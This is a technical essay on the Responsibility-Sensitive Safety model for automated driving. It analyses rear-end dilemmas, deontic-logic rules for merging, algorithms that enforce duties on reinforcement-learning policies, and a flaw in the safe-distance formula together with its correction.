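The hardest case for RSS is a car with danger both in front and behind. Suppose three vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle is 66 m behind a car, which is the minimum safe distance. A truck follows 12 m behind the ego vehicle, although the truck's safe distance is 113 m.

The car ahead now brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 m. The gap becomes unsafe at once, and the ego vehicle has 1 s to respond before it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The truck driver is looking at a phone. Three seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, the driver looks up and brakes at 6 m/s², whatever the ego vehicle does.

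| What the ego vehicle does | Truck behind | Car ahead | Under RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | hits it at 6.9 m/s | 33 m away at the time of the crash | allowed |
| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s² | hits it at 13.9 m/s | 48 m away at the time of the crash | allowed |
| Holds its speed for 1 s, then brakes at 2.9 m/s² | comes within 0.8 m | 2 m away when the ego vehicle stops | forbidden |
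| Holds its speed for 1 s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | comes within 3 m | 5.6 m away when the ego vehicle stops | forbidden |
| Accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² | comes within 2.7 m | 6.5 m away when the ego vehicle stops | allowed |

If the ego vehicle holds its speed and then brakes as gently as RSS allows, the truck hits it with 33 m of empty road ahead. A gentler stop or a short acceleration would avoid both crashes, but RSS forbids them because the gap ahead is unsafe, while allowing full braking, which doubles the speed of the impact.

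Rule 5 does not help. Under the naive prediction, the truck never brakes, so any plan in which the ego vehicle stops in its lane ends in a predicted crash and does not count as an evasive manoeuvre. The short acceleration would also be illegal because it does not begin with braking. The ego vehicle could brake while steering into a free lane, but with a lateral acceleration of 0.2 m/s², it would move only about 0.6 m sideways before the truck arrived.

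The last row of the table shows how the ego vehicle can avoid both crashes while following RSS. A car may accelerate during its response time because the safe distance already accounts for this, as Intel also points out. The ego vehicle can therefore accelerate for that one second, then brake at the required rate. Accelerating after that second would break the rule. The allowance is meant to cover the delay before a car reacts, but a fast computer can use it deliberately.

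The better options also depend on the truck driver looking up in time. If the driver looks up two seconds later, the truck hits the ego vehicle at about 10 m/s whether the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² straight after its response time or accelerates for half a second first. But accelerating leaves the ego vehicle 18 m from the stationary car at impact, instead of 34 m. If the impact pushed it back up to 20 m/s, it would need 25 m to stop at 8 m/s², so accelerating could cause a second crash.

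### Evidence on braking and rear-end crashes

Automatic braking systems already on the road can make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for cars with such systems and the same models without them. Collision warning combined with automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the one ahead but raised by 20% the rate at which they were hit from behind.

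These systems did not use RSS, and automatic braking does not always lead to such an increase. Cars with a simpler system that braked only at low speeds and gave no warning were 12% less likely to be hit from behind.

In *Safety-Metric Based Emergency Braking System Considering Both Lead and Following Vehicles*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) take the 20% increase as a sign that abrupt braking endangers the car behind. They extended RSS with a safe distance for that car, based on how hard the ego vehicle can brake without causing a crash. Their system receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from roadside equipment. It delays emergency braking as long as it predicts that the gaps ahead and behind will both stay safe, and it always prioritizes the gap ahead.

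In one simulated motorway emergency, braking at once led to a rear-end crash with an energy of 40.3 kJ. Waiting 0.3 s before braking reduced the total crash energy to 19.4 kJ, but waiting 0.6 s raised it to 167.3 kJ. The short useful delay ended before the gap ahead became unsafe, so the ego vehicle did not have to break the original RSS rule.

In 100 further simulations with random starting conditions, the average crash energy fell from 198.2 to 152.8 kJ. The proportion that ended in a crash fell only from 66% to 61%, which could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. A separate project, *Predictive AEB Activation for Secondary Collision Risk Reduction*, also found a tendency towards fewer secondary collisions when it changed the timing of automatic braking in simulations.

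The largest reported gains come from letting the middle vehicle choose how it brakes. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, simulated three vehicles in a line. The first makes an emergency stop, the last brakes as hard as it can after a delay, and the middle one chooses its braking to minimize total harm. They measure the harm in each collision by the square of the speed difference, divided between the two vehicles according to their masses. They compared three strategies in 10,000 random cases:

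| Middle vehicle's strategy | Cases with a crash | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes as hard as it can | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Brakes at the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Uses a learned braking pattern, with the best constant rate as a fallback | 59–60% | 5.6–5.7 |

In one of their scenarios, a learned strategy accelerated before braking hard, much like the car in the example above. They also found that with full braking, larger starting gaps led to more harm on average. The middle vehicle braked earlier and harder than the last one, so their speeds had more time to diverge when the gap was larger.

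These results count against full braking more than against RSS, which requires only moderate braking. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, say that the required braking rate is kept comfortable partly because of tailgaters. The vehicles in the simulations were only 5 to 10 m apart at speeds of 18 to 22 m/s, far closer than RSS allows. All three also exchanged information by radio, so the middle vehicle had data on how hard the other two could brake and when the last one would start braking.

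The effects can also reach further back than three vehicles. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how each driver's delay adds to the delays of those in front. The first driver behind a braking car may therefore stop in time while others further back collide.

### Is a predictable rule worth a worse crash?

In the example with the truck, RSS forbids two actions that would have prevented a crash. The best defence of this is that the ego vehicle usually cannot predict when the driver behind will brake. It can measure the gap ahead, and its own braking ability is known, so it can guarantee that it will not hit the car in front. If it gave up that guarantee, it would be relying on the truck driver to look up in time, and the occupants of the car ahead would share the risk.

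The rule also makes blame easy to assign. The truck driver did not keep a safe distance and is responsible for hitting the ego vehicle. Hasuo compares the reasoning behind RSS to excusing a driver who hits a car stopped instantly by a comet, because nobody could reasonably have prepared for that. If the ego vehicle broke the rule to escape the truck and then hit the car ahead, it would be responsible for that crash, even if its choice had been sensible. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to follow the rule.

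But clear blame does not make the crash less severe, and the argument from ignorance is weaker if the car has good information. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the middle vehicle had that information, and a fixed rule of full braking would have required ignoring it. Predictability also matters less when the driver behind is looking at a phone.

A modest revision would keep the duty to the car ahead and make better use of the freedom RSS already gives. The ego vehicle could account for the vehicle behind during its response time and, as in the system by Park and colleagues, before the gap ahead becomes unsafe. This would have prevented the crash in the example without changing the rules. It would not help once the response time has run out, and the ego vehicle would still have to estimate whether the driver behind is likely to react.

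De Iaco and colleagues revise the rules to let a car swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder instead of braking, and prove that nobody crashes if everyone follows the extended rules. The ego vehicle would then not have to slow down in front of the truck. If it swerved, the truck would stop about 10 m short of the car ahead, but would hit that car if the truck driver reacted half a second later. The swerve would then have moved the crash to two other vehicles, which the pairwise duties do not cover.

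*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) brings back a duty to accelerate, but for cars in the next lane. If the ego vehicle has to avoid a braking car and can communicate with its neighbours, one of them may have to speed up to make room for it. In a simulation of such an emergency, the ego vehicle slowed from 21.5 to 16.6 m/s with this cooperation, and to 4.9 m/s without it. Braking less reduces the danger from behind. But the neighbour may be too close to the car ahead of it. In that case, the contradiction in Remark 1 returns unless the rules suspend the neighbour's duty to make room.

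## Merging without waiting for a perfect gap

The cooperative version of RSS can oblige a car in the next lane to make room. In ordinary traffic, a car changing lanes or pulling out of a side road has to find its own gap, and it needs a rule for how much it may inconvenience other drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car must wait for a gap so large that everyone else can carry on as before. They call this over-cautious because a car that followed it would block traffic. They want a car without priority at a junction to be able to pull out as long as the approaching car can stop in time, which they consider crucial in dense traffic.

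Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn onto a road where another car is approaching at 14 m/s. If the ego vehicle pulls away at 2 m/s², it needs 7 s to reach the same speed, and the other car gains 49 m on it. Under the over-cautious rule, the gap must be at least 49 m. Under RSS, about 37 m is enough with the values used earlier for this speed, because the other driver can brake. So if the approaching car is 40 m away, RSS allows the ego vehicle to go, and the other driver has to slow down.

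### A duty not to wait

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a sixth rule, based on this idea, to the five rules of RSS. In 2020 they worded it as an instruction not to wait for a perfect gap.

They took "waiting" to mean that the car does not proceed (p) until others have given it the right of way (g), with p and g as in the right-of-way rule. In symbols, this is g R ¬p, where R stands for "release": ¬p has to stay true until g releases the car from it. In the 2020 version, this covers only the next N time steps. If w means "the ego vehicle wants to change lanes", the sixth rule becomes:

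⊙([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: g R ¬p]] / w)

In words, under the condition that it wants to change lanes, the ego vehicle ought to see to it that it does not deliberately see to it that it waits. (The 2020 paper prints g and ¬p in the opposite order. Read literally, any car that has not yet entered the conflict region would then count as having waited, and the duty would be empty. The 2021 paper has the intended order.)

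Shea-Blymyer and Abbas comment that assertive driving in RSS "requires that an AV sometimes force its way", and that the formula expresses this. They add that the formula does not rush the car, which can wait. Only the comment about not rushing fits the formula. The duty has the same form as the refraining version of rule 1, which a tailgater can fulfil by leaving some chance of safety. Here the car fulfils the duty by leaving some chance that it will push in. It can wait at the line indefinitely, provided that it could still go at every moment. The duty excludes only actions that commit the car to waiting, such as stopping so far back that it could not reach the gap within N steps.

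### A duty that needs a forbidden future

The duty not to wait is hard to reconcile with the right-of-way ban, under which the ego vehicle ought to see to it that it never proceeds unless others have given it the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give conditions under which a car can have both duties, but don't include a proof. Each of the car's optimal actions must leave open a future in which it breaks the ban. In that future, the car must face another choice before it breaks the ban, and the optimal action at that point must rule that future out.

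The car fulfils its duty not to wait only if the forbidden future, in which it goes before others give way, remains possible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this result counter-intuitive, but they see no violation. A car that always acts optimally will use its later choice to avoid that future, so it never actually takes the right of way.

A small example has the structure they describe:

| Choice now | Choice at the next moment | Does the car break the ban? | Value |
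|---|---|---|---|
| Draw level with the gap | Wait for the other car to make room | no | 9 |
| Draw level with the gap | Push in | yes | 3 |
| Stay back and wait | none needed | no | 2 |

Drawing level is the only optimal action now because both outcomes that can follow it are better than staying back. Drawing level leaves the car free to push in, so the car has a duty not to wait and fulfils that duty by drawing level. At the next moment, waiting for room is worth 9 and pushing in is worth only 3, so a car that acts optimally does not push in.

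However, the car in this example does not have both duties at once. In DAU, it ought to keep the ban only if it does so in *every* future of every optimal action, and drawing level has a future in which the car pushes in. The ban becomes a duty only at the next moment, once waiting for room is the optimal action. The condition meant to allow both duties therefore removes one of them. By the paper's definitions, a car that wants to change lanes can have both duties at once only if it waits in every future still open to it, and then the duty not to wait is empty.

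The duty also depends on ranking pushing in above staying back, which few designers would do. If pushing in were worth 1 instead of 3, drawing level would no longer dominate staying back, so both actions would be optimal. Since staying back commits the car to waiting, the duty not to wait would disappear.

The appeal to a later choice works better for duties that cover a whole policy instead of a single action. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) defines such duties so that an agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal policy guarantees A. In the example, the optimal policy is to draw level and then wait for room. This policy obeys the ban, so the ban is a duty from the start. But it also guarantees that the car waits, so the car has no duty of this kind not to wait. The two rules are compatible if the ban applies to the policy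 and the duty not to wait applies only to the present action. A car with both duties that acted optimally would never push in, contrary to the comment that it must sometimes force its way.

### A permission instead

In 2021, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas dropped both this result and the comment about forcing one's way. They reworded the sixth rule so that a car does not *have to* wait forever for a perfect gap, and they treated it as one case of assertive driving, which they define as permission not to drive conservatively. If χ (chi) describes conservative driving in a situation Ω (omega), the permission is:

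P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: χ]] / Ω)

For a lane change, conservative driving means waiting, and the situation is that the car wants to change lanes:

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: g R ¬p]] / w)

A car that is planning to change lanes may ensure that it does not deliberately wait, but it may also wait.

The duty requires every optimal action to leave the car free to push in, while the permission requires only one to do so. The permission is closer to how people judge drivers, since a nervous driver who lets ten cars pass may annoy those behind but has hardly done anything wrong.

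Weakening the rule still leaves it in conflict with the ban. If the car ought to keep the ban, none of its optimal actions leaves it free to push in, so it also lacks the permission. There are two marginal exceptions. A car that has to wait whatever it does trivially has the permission. A car that goes in the same time step in which others give way may also count as not having waited, because under the 2021 definition of R they have to give way earlier than that.

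The conflict arises because both rules use g. In RSS, the other driver must still be able to stop in time but need not have given way yet. A closer translation would use a separate statement s for "the approaching driver can stop in time". The ban would become □(¬s ⇒ ¬p), and the sixth rule would keep g. A car that pulls out when the other is 40 m away would then neither wait nor break the ban, so the permission, or even the duty, could coexist with the ban. But s depends on speeds and distances, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas deliberately left out of their translation.

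### Civil and uncivil merges

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the permission on the motorway automaton from their collision checks. They examined a state called passEntry, in which, to judge by its name, the car passes an entrance to the motorway. They left out the condition that the car wants to change lanes, and they distinguished two permissions:

- The *assertive* permission allows the car not to wait deliberately, as in the sixth rule.
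- The *aggressive* permission allows it to ensure deliberately that it does not wait. They consider this harder to defend morally.

The original automaton has the assertive permission only trivially, because every run from passEntry counts as waiting, whatever the weights are. It lacks the aggressive permission because none of its actions guarantees that the car will push in.

They then changed the automaton so that, when the ego vehicle joins the motorway, it chooses between a civil merge, after which it always yields to traffic it meets later, and an uncivil merge, after which it may refuse to yield. They also modelled a second driver, who normally avoids a crash. This removes most of the transitions into the collision state. A crash now happens only if the ego vehicle refuses to yield and the second driver is determined to be aggressive too.

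Two sets of weights were tried on the modified automaton. Under one, yielding is the only optimal action in passEntry, while under the other, refusing to yield is an optimal action.

| In the state passEntry | Original automaton | Modified, only yielding is optimal | Modified, refusing is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| Assertive permission | yes, trivially | no | yes |
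| Aggressive permission | no | no | yes |

When only yielding is optimal, the car has a real duty to avoid an immediate collision, which it never had in traffic in the original automaton. But it isn't permitted to be assertive, because its one optimal action commits it to waiting. When refusing is optimal, the car has both permissions but loses the duty to avoid an immediate collision, because refusing can lead directly to one.

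No other weights would give this car both the duty and permission to be assertive, because its only alternative to waiting is to refuse to yield, which always carries a risk of collision. The problem is the set of available actions. RSS lets a driver go when the other driver can stop in time, but the automaton has no such action. If a designer added one that could not lead directly to the collision state, the car could be assertive and still have the duty.

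For the duty to hold, the designer also has to value yielding more than a successful refusal. Giving a crash a much lower value would not be enough, because dominance ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also imagine that the car is an ambulance, which sometimes has to leave the motorway early. In the original automaton, the ambulance may reach the exit within n steps whenever that is possible, but in the modified one it can lose this permission after a civil merge. This happens if the weights make civil cruising the optimal action, because every optimal run then spends at least one more moment on the motorway before the exit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the result as ethically difficult, since insisting on defensive driving removes a permission the ambulance might need.

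The loss may be small. The ambulance lacks the permission only if every optimal action rules out reaching the exit in time. Cruising for one more moment rules that out if the ambulance has to exit at the next step, but not necessarily if it has a few steps left. Making the permission conditional on an emergency would not help once the emergency has begun, because a condition that is already settled makes no difference in DAU. The designer would need separate weights for emergencies and would have to recheck all the other duties under them.

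### Changing the policy instead of the weights

In 2021, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggested that a program might adjust the weights automatically until the car had the desired duties. In later work, they leave the weights alone and change how the agent acts instead. They argue that balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows. If designers write each duty as a separate formula, they can see what the agent gives up to meet it.

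The method uses Expected Act Utilitarianism, the logic in which an optimal action has the highest expected value. The agent is modelled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each result of an action. The algorithm for checking a duty has three steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected reward, using value iteration.
2. Delete every transition that this policy does not use.
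3. Have an existing program, Storm, check whether what remains satisfies the formula, for example "the probability of a crash is at most 1%".

If several policies are equally good, the algorithm picks one by a fixed rule and checks only that one, although the definition requires all of them to guarantee the result. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this for simplicity and say that a modified version could check every optimal policy. If yielding and refusing had the same expected value for a merging car, the car would have no duty to avoid a collision under the definition, but the algorithm would find that duty if it picked the policy that yields.

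The speed test for the algorithm used a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, in a model with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions. Checking whether the agent had a given duty took a reported 21 to 25 seconds, while checking whether *any* policy could ensure the same result took 47 to 63 seconds.

If the most rewarding policy does not satisfy the formula, a second algorithm modifies it. The policy gives each action in each state a probability, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in these probabilities would affect two quantities: the chance of satisfying the formula and the expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways of using this information:

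- *Line search* mixes the policy most likely to satisfy the formula with the most rewarding one, in varying proportions, and keeps the best mixture that meets the required probability.
- *Average gradient* changes the policy in a direction halfway between the one that most improves the chance of satisfying the formula and the one that most improves the reward.
- *Alternating gradient* improves the chance of satisfying the formula while it is below the required probability, and otherwise improves the reward.

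The main experiment uses a toy world with no traffic. A drone crosses a small grid in high wind to carry biohazardous material to a hospital. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in one of the other directions. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other cell. It has a duty to avoid a children's playground with a probability of at least 0.75, which requires a route almost twice as long. Without this duty, the best expected reward is 142.

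Line search found no acceptable policy better than the safest one, where it had started. As the mixture moved away from that policy, the expected reward fell at first and began to recover only after about 40 of the 100 steps. By about step 50, the chance of avoiding the playground had fallen below the 0.75 threshold. Average gradient raised that chance to almost 1, with an expected reward just under 110. Alternating gradient reached an expected reward of almost 120, nearly 10% more than either of the other methods, but its chance of avoiding the playground oscillated around 0.75. A designer who used it would have to stop when the chance was above the threshold.

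Because these policies can be random, the method could produce strange driving at a merge. Suppose refusing to yield leads to a crash 2% of the time and yielding never does, the car has a duty to keep the risk at or below 1%, and refusing earns more reward than yielding. The best policy that fulfils the duty then refuses at random half the time. Other drivers would find this car hard to predict, and after a crash it would be difficult to explain why it had yielded to one driver and not to the next.

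Like the right-of-way rule, a variant of the drone's duty offers two alternatives. The drone should either avoid the playground or visit a checkpoint for a cargo inspection. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found a policy for each alternative and kept the better one. The policy of avoiding the playground had a value of almost 120, and the checkpoint policy had a value of less than 40. The checkpoint policy did badly because it had no memory. The drone could have taken the short route after the inspection, but the policy gave the same instructions for a cell whether or not the inspection had taken place. A merging car would have the same difficulty with "wait until others have given way" unless its current state recorded whether they had done so.

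They also tested the method when the agent does not know the rewards in advance. They generated 24 random grids, each 12 cells by 12, with 10 impassable cells, 10 pits worth −10, 10 coins worth 5 and a goal worth 10. The agent had a duty to avoid all the coins, despite their value, with a probability above 0.75. While it explored, a "shield" blocked any action that would violate the duty. With alternating gradient, the average chance of fulfilling the duty rose but levelled off below the threshold. When the agent relied on the shield alone and otherwise pursued only rewards, it never learned to avoid coins. Without the shield, its chance of fulfilling the duty would have been below 0.2 on average, so a car trained in this way would still need the shield on the road.

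### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas also look for the most rewarding policy that fulfils a duty, but they consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. In the merging example, the car would therefore always yield. Their algorithm handles duties such as "with a probability of at least 90%, reach the goal without entering a hazard first":

1. Start with a policy that fulfils the duty.
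2. Take one state and calculate, for each available action, the probability of reaching the goal safely from there if the agent takes this action and then follows its current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below the required level. (If the agent cannot reach the goal safely from this state at all, keep every action.)
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it is better than the current one.
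5. Repeat this for the other states until a full round brings no change.

The paper presents a proof that the algorithm always ends with a policy that fulfils the duty and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. The proof assumes that the policy still fulfils the duty after every accepted change. This is not guaranteed, because step 3 tests the probability from the state under consideration, while the duty concerns the probability from the starting state.

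Suppose a car on a slip road has a duty to ensure at least a 90% chance of merging without making anyone brake hard. It has a 95% chance of finding a gap before the slip road ends, and otherwise has to force its way in. Its initial policy is to merge carefully once it finds a gap, which always works, so its overall chance of success is 95%. Merging quickly works 92% of the time and earns more reward. Since 92% is above 90%, the algorithm switches to merging quickly. The overall probability falls to 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87%, and the car no longer fulfils its duty. To prevent this, the algorithm could recalculate the probability from the starting state before accepting a change, which would add one calculation for each action it considers.

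Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two toy worlds, neither of which models traffic. One has four states, and the other has six and represents a robot moving around a grid. Both are small enough that the best policy can be found by trying every policy.

In the four-state world, the algorithm found the best policy for both duties tested, with values of 71.05 and 69.98. In the six-state world, with a duty to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped too early, at a value of 26.03, although the best policy was worth 78.71. The algorithm changes the policy one state at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing two states together.

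Letting the algorithm sometimes choose a permitted action at random can free it from such a dead end. In one run in the six-state world, where the duty was to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, the policy's value started at 149.71, fell to 149.53 after a random change, and then rose to 168.42, the value of the best policy. But even at the best setting, with 40% of choices made at random, only 42 of 100 runs found that policy. Makarova and Abbas note that the algorithm would eventually reach the best policy if it ran forever, but that this amounts to little more than trying everything. The reported calculations took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, but these times are a poor guide to how long a model of a real merge with many cars would take.

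Both methods also treat other drivers only as probabilities, but drivers may push in more often if they know a car yields at merges. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) derives duties from expected value in a logic that covers strategic interaction between several agents with incomplete information. This logic would suit a merge better.

Changing the policy also raises a problem for the logic. In Expected Act Utilitarianism, an agent ought to do what its optimal policy guarantees. If a car's most rewarding policy is to push in, the car has no duty to yield, and giving it a more careful policy does not create one. Makarova and Abbas answer that there are two rewards, an explicit one that represents the car's mission and an implicit one that would make fulfilling the duty optimal. They never construct the implicit reward, and they suspect that rewards added up step by step may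 be unable to capture some duties. A designer would then need a logical formula to specify which futures deserve a high value, and the duty would already be written into that formula. They acknowledge that this seems to make the implicit reward unnecessary, which conflicts with the logic's premise that duties follow from values.

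## A safe-distance formula that allows a crash

RSS uses its safe-distance formula to determine whether a driver can stop in time. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that for some values the cars collide even at a gap that satisfies the formula. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, the calculation can show it stopping behind the front car even though it would have hit that car before then.

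Intel funded the study as part of a project to check and improve RSS. Koopman and colleagues noticed the fault when they calculated safe distances for different road conditions and analysed the results with a modelling program.

### Two cars that touch before they stop

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The front car brakes at 5 m/s². The rear car responds after 0.5 s, without accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 71.25 m to stop and the front car needs 90 m. The formula therefore gives −18.75 m, which is treated as zero, so any gap counts as safe under the formula.

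| Time | Rear car has travelled | Front car has travelled | Speeds (rear, front) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15.0 m | 14.4 m | 30 and 27.5 m/s | −0.6 m |
| 1.33 s | 37.2 m | 35.6 m | both 23.3 m/s | −1.7 m |
| 4.25 s | 71.25 m | 82.3 m | 0 and 8.75 m/s | +11.1 m |
| 6 s | 71.25 m | 90 m | both 0 | +18.75 m |

The gap shrinks until the two speeds are equal, then grows. The cars must start about 1.7 m apart to avoid touching in the first 1.33 s. If they start 1 m apart, they touch after 0.67 s at a relative speed of 2 m/s.

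The 1.7 m difference matters even though nobody should follow so closely at this speed. The formula also determines when the rear car has to start responding, so the fault affects larger gaps too. Suppose the rear car is 20 m behind and holds its speed for as long as RSS allows. Under the formula, the gap becomes unsafe 1.29 s after the front car starts to brake. The rear car brakes half a second later and hits the front car at 2.9 m/s. To avoid the crash, it would have had to start responding about 0.06 s earlier.

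A rear car that waits as long as the formula allows stops exactly where the front car does. If it would reach that point before the front car, it must hit the front car on the way. With these values, that happens from any starting gap below about 34 m.

The crash is more severe if the rear car is travelling faster than the front car. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² after one second. The rear car hits the front car at about 7 m/s, even though their stopping distances alone would leave it almost 12 m behind. The RSS formula would allow a gap of 8.3 m, but avoiding a crash takes 23.6 m.

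### The corrected condition

Tracking the gap until the cars' speeds are equal gives the correction. As before, v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b and B are the braking rates of the rear and front cars.

1. During the response time, the gap shrinks by (v − w)·ρ + ½·(a + B)·ρ².
2. At the end of that time, the rear car is faster by u = v − w + (a + B)·ρ.
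3. From then on, both cars brake. If b is greater than B, the difference in speed falls at the rate b − B, and the gap shrinks by a further u² / (2(b − B)) before it starts to grow.

The gap must therefore be at least

(v − w)·ρ + ½·(a + B)·ρ² + u² / (2(b − B))

In the first example, the response time accounts for 0.625 m and the braking for 1.042 m, which makes 1.67 m.

Koopman and colleagues use this distance, if it is larger than the original one, whenever the rear car has the better brakes and is still the faster car at the end of the response time. They should also require that the rear car stops first. Otherwise the speeds never become equal while both cars are moving, and the formula in effect calculates the distance as if the cars rolled backwards after stopping. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s, with braking rates of 6 and 5 m/s² respectively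 and a response time of 0.5 s. The original formula correctly gives 80 m, but the corrected one gives 264 m. This error can't cause a crash, but it would make a car far too cautious when it approaches slow traffic.

The third condition was already known in 2016, a year before Mobileye published RSS. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, wanted to turn the safe-distance rule of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into a number. They used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, and distinguished three cases by where the rear car stops:

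- If it stops before the place where the front car began to brake, there is no crash.
- If it stops at or beyond the front car's final position, there is a crash.
- If it stops between these two places, there is a crash only if the front car is slower, has weaker brakes and stops later, and the gap is no larger than (v − w)² / (2(b − B)).

This last distance comes from the corrected formula for a car that responds instantly, which Rizaldi and colleagues assumed an automated car could nearly do. A later version of the proofs, by Rizaldi and Immler (2026), has a separate chapter on safe distances with a reaction time.

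### What the original proof assumed

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case in their proof of the formula by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Then, once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from that point on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so comparing where the cars stop is enough. The proof is correct, but the assumption appears only there, and someone who copies the formula from the statement of the result could easily miss it.

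The assumption concerns the values in the formula, not the actual brakes. A front car with worn brakes isn't a problem as long as the formula allows for strong ones, because a car that brakes gently is always further ahead than it would be if it braked hard. The fault appears only when a designer sets B below b, which doesn't happen with the usual RSS values.

The formula could allow a crash when designers adapt its values to individual vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger braking rate b for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than a typical driver. Lin and colleagues' motion planner uses the original formula with a separate braking limit for each vehicle ahead. If that limit were lower than the ego vehicle's own braking rate, for example behind a heavily loaded truck, the planner could accept a gap that is too small.

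A simple precaution is never to set B below b. Althoff and Lösch proved that comparing the cars' stopping positions is also enough when both brake equally hard. In the first example, raising B from 5 to 8 m/s² gives a safe distance of 15 m, which is 13 m more than necessary.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues later generalised the definition of a safe distance in *Vision Zero* (2019). They describe how each car stops with a braking profile, which gives the car's speed at every moment. A distance is safe if both cars come to a full stop without colliding. This definition rules out a crash during braking whatever profiles the designer chooses, but the designer has to check for a collision throughout the stop, which can take more than one subtraction.

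### The cost of assuming strong brakes

Setting B high avoids this fault but requires the car to keep a longer distance. In the example that introduced the formula, the safe distance at 30 m/s was 83 m with B at 8 m/s². It rises to 102 m with B at 12 m/s², and as B grows without limit it approaches 139 m, the distance needed behind a stationary car.

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake. Koopman and colleagues point out that better tyres, new brakes, low tyre pressure and even the strength of the driver's leg can all shorten the front car's stopping distance. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1g (about 9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this is true of every car on public roads. Even a correct braking limit would not cover a front car that hits a boulder and stops faster than its brakes allow.

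The assumed acceleration during the response time can matter just as much. Intel calculated the safe distance for two cars at 50 km/h with a response time of 2 s. If the rear car may accelerate at about 4 m/s² during this time, the distance doubles from 40 to 80 m. German drivers customarily leave 25 m at this speed. Intel therefore suggests a rule that cars may accelerate only up to the speed limit. A car already at a 50 km/h limit would then need only 40 m.

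Another option would be to drop the assumed acceleration when the ego vehicle's plan doesn't include accelerating. Intel decided against this, partly because a car can speed up unintentionally on a slope and because the required distance would still apply if regulators adopted the RSS formulas.

### Hills, ice and curves

The formula treats braking rates as fixed numbers, but they depend on the tyres and the road. On a flat road, a car can brake at no more than μ·g, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A downhill slope lowers this limit because the tyres press less firmly on the road and gravity pulls the car forwards. A bend also lowers it because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total and the bend requires 5 m/s², only about 6 m/s² is left for braking.

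On flat ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 320 m to stop after its brakes take hold. On a 10% downhill slope of the same ice, gravity cancels the braking, so the car cannot stop and no gap is large enough.

The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes in a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice. Their most extreme example is a steep valley with an icy floor. The front car slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back and hits the ego vehicle, which has also slid to the bottom. The ego vehicle had left a large gap, but its size was based on the assumption that the front car would not come back.

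A car that always prepared for such a valley would have to stay about a kilometre behind the car ahead, even on a dry summer's day. Koopman and colleagues do not think other road users would tolerate this.

### Dividing the road into small domains

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, into smaller sets called micro-operational design domains, each with its own limits. One might cover flat, dry roads, and another steep, icy ones. Within each, the car uses the worst values that can occur there instead of the worst that can occur anywhere.

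To illustrate the idea, they calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 0.3g. Some of the results, in metres, are:

| Front car's braking | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1g | 0.3–0.4g | 0.6–1.0g | over 1g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| over 1g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

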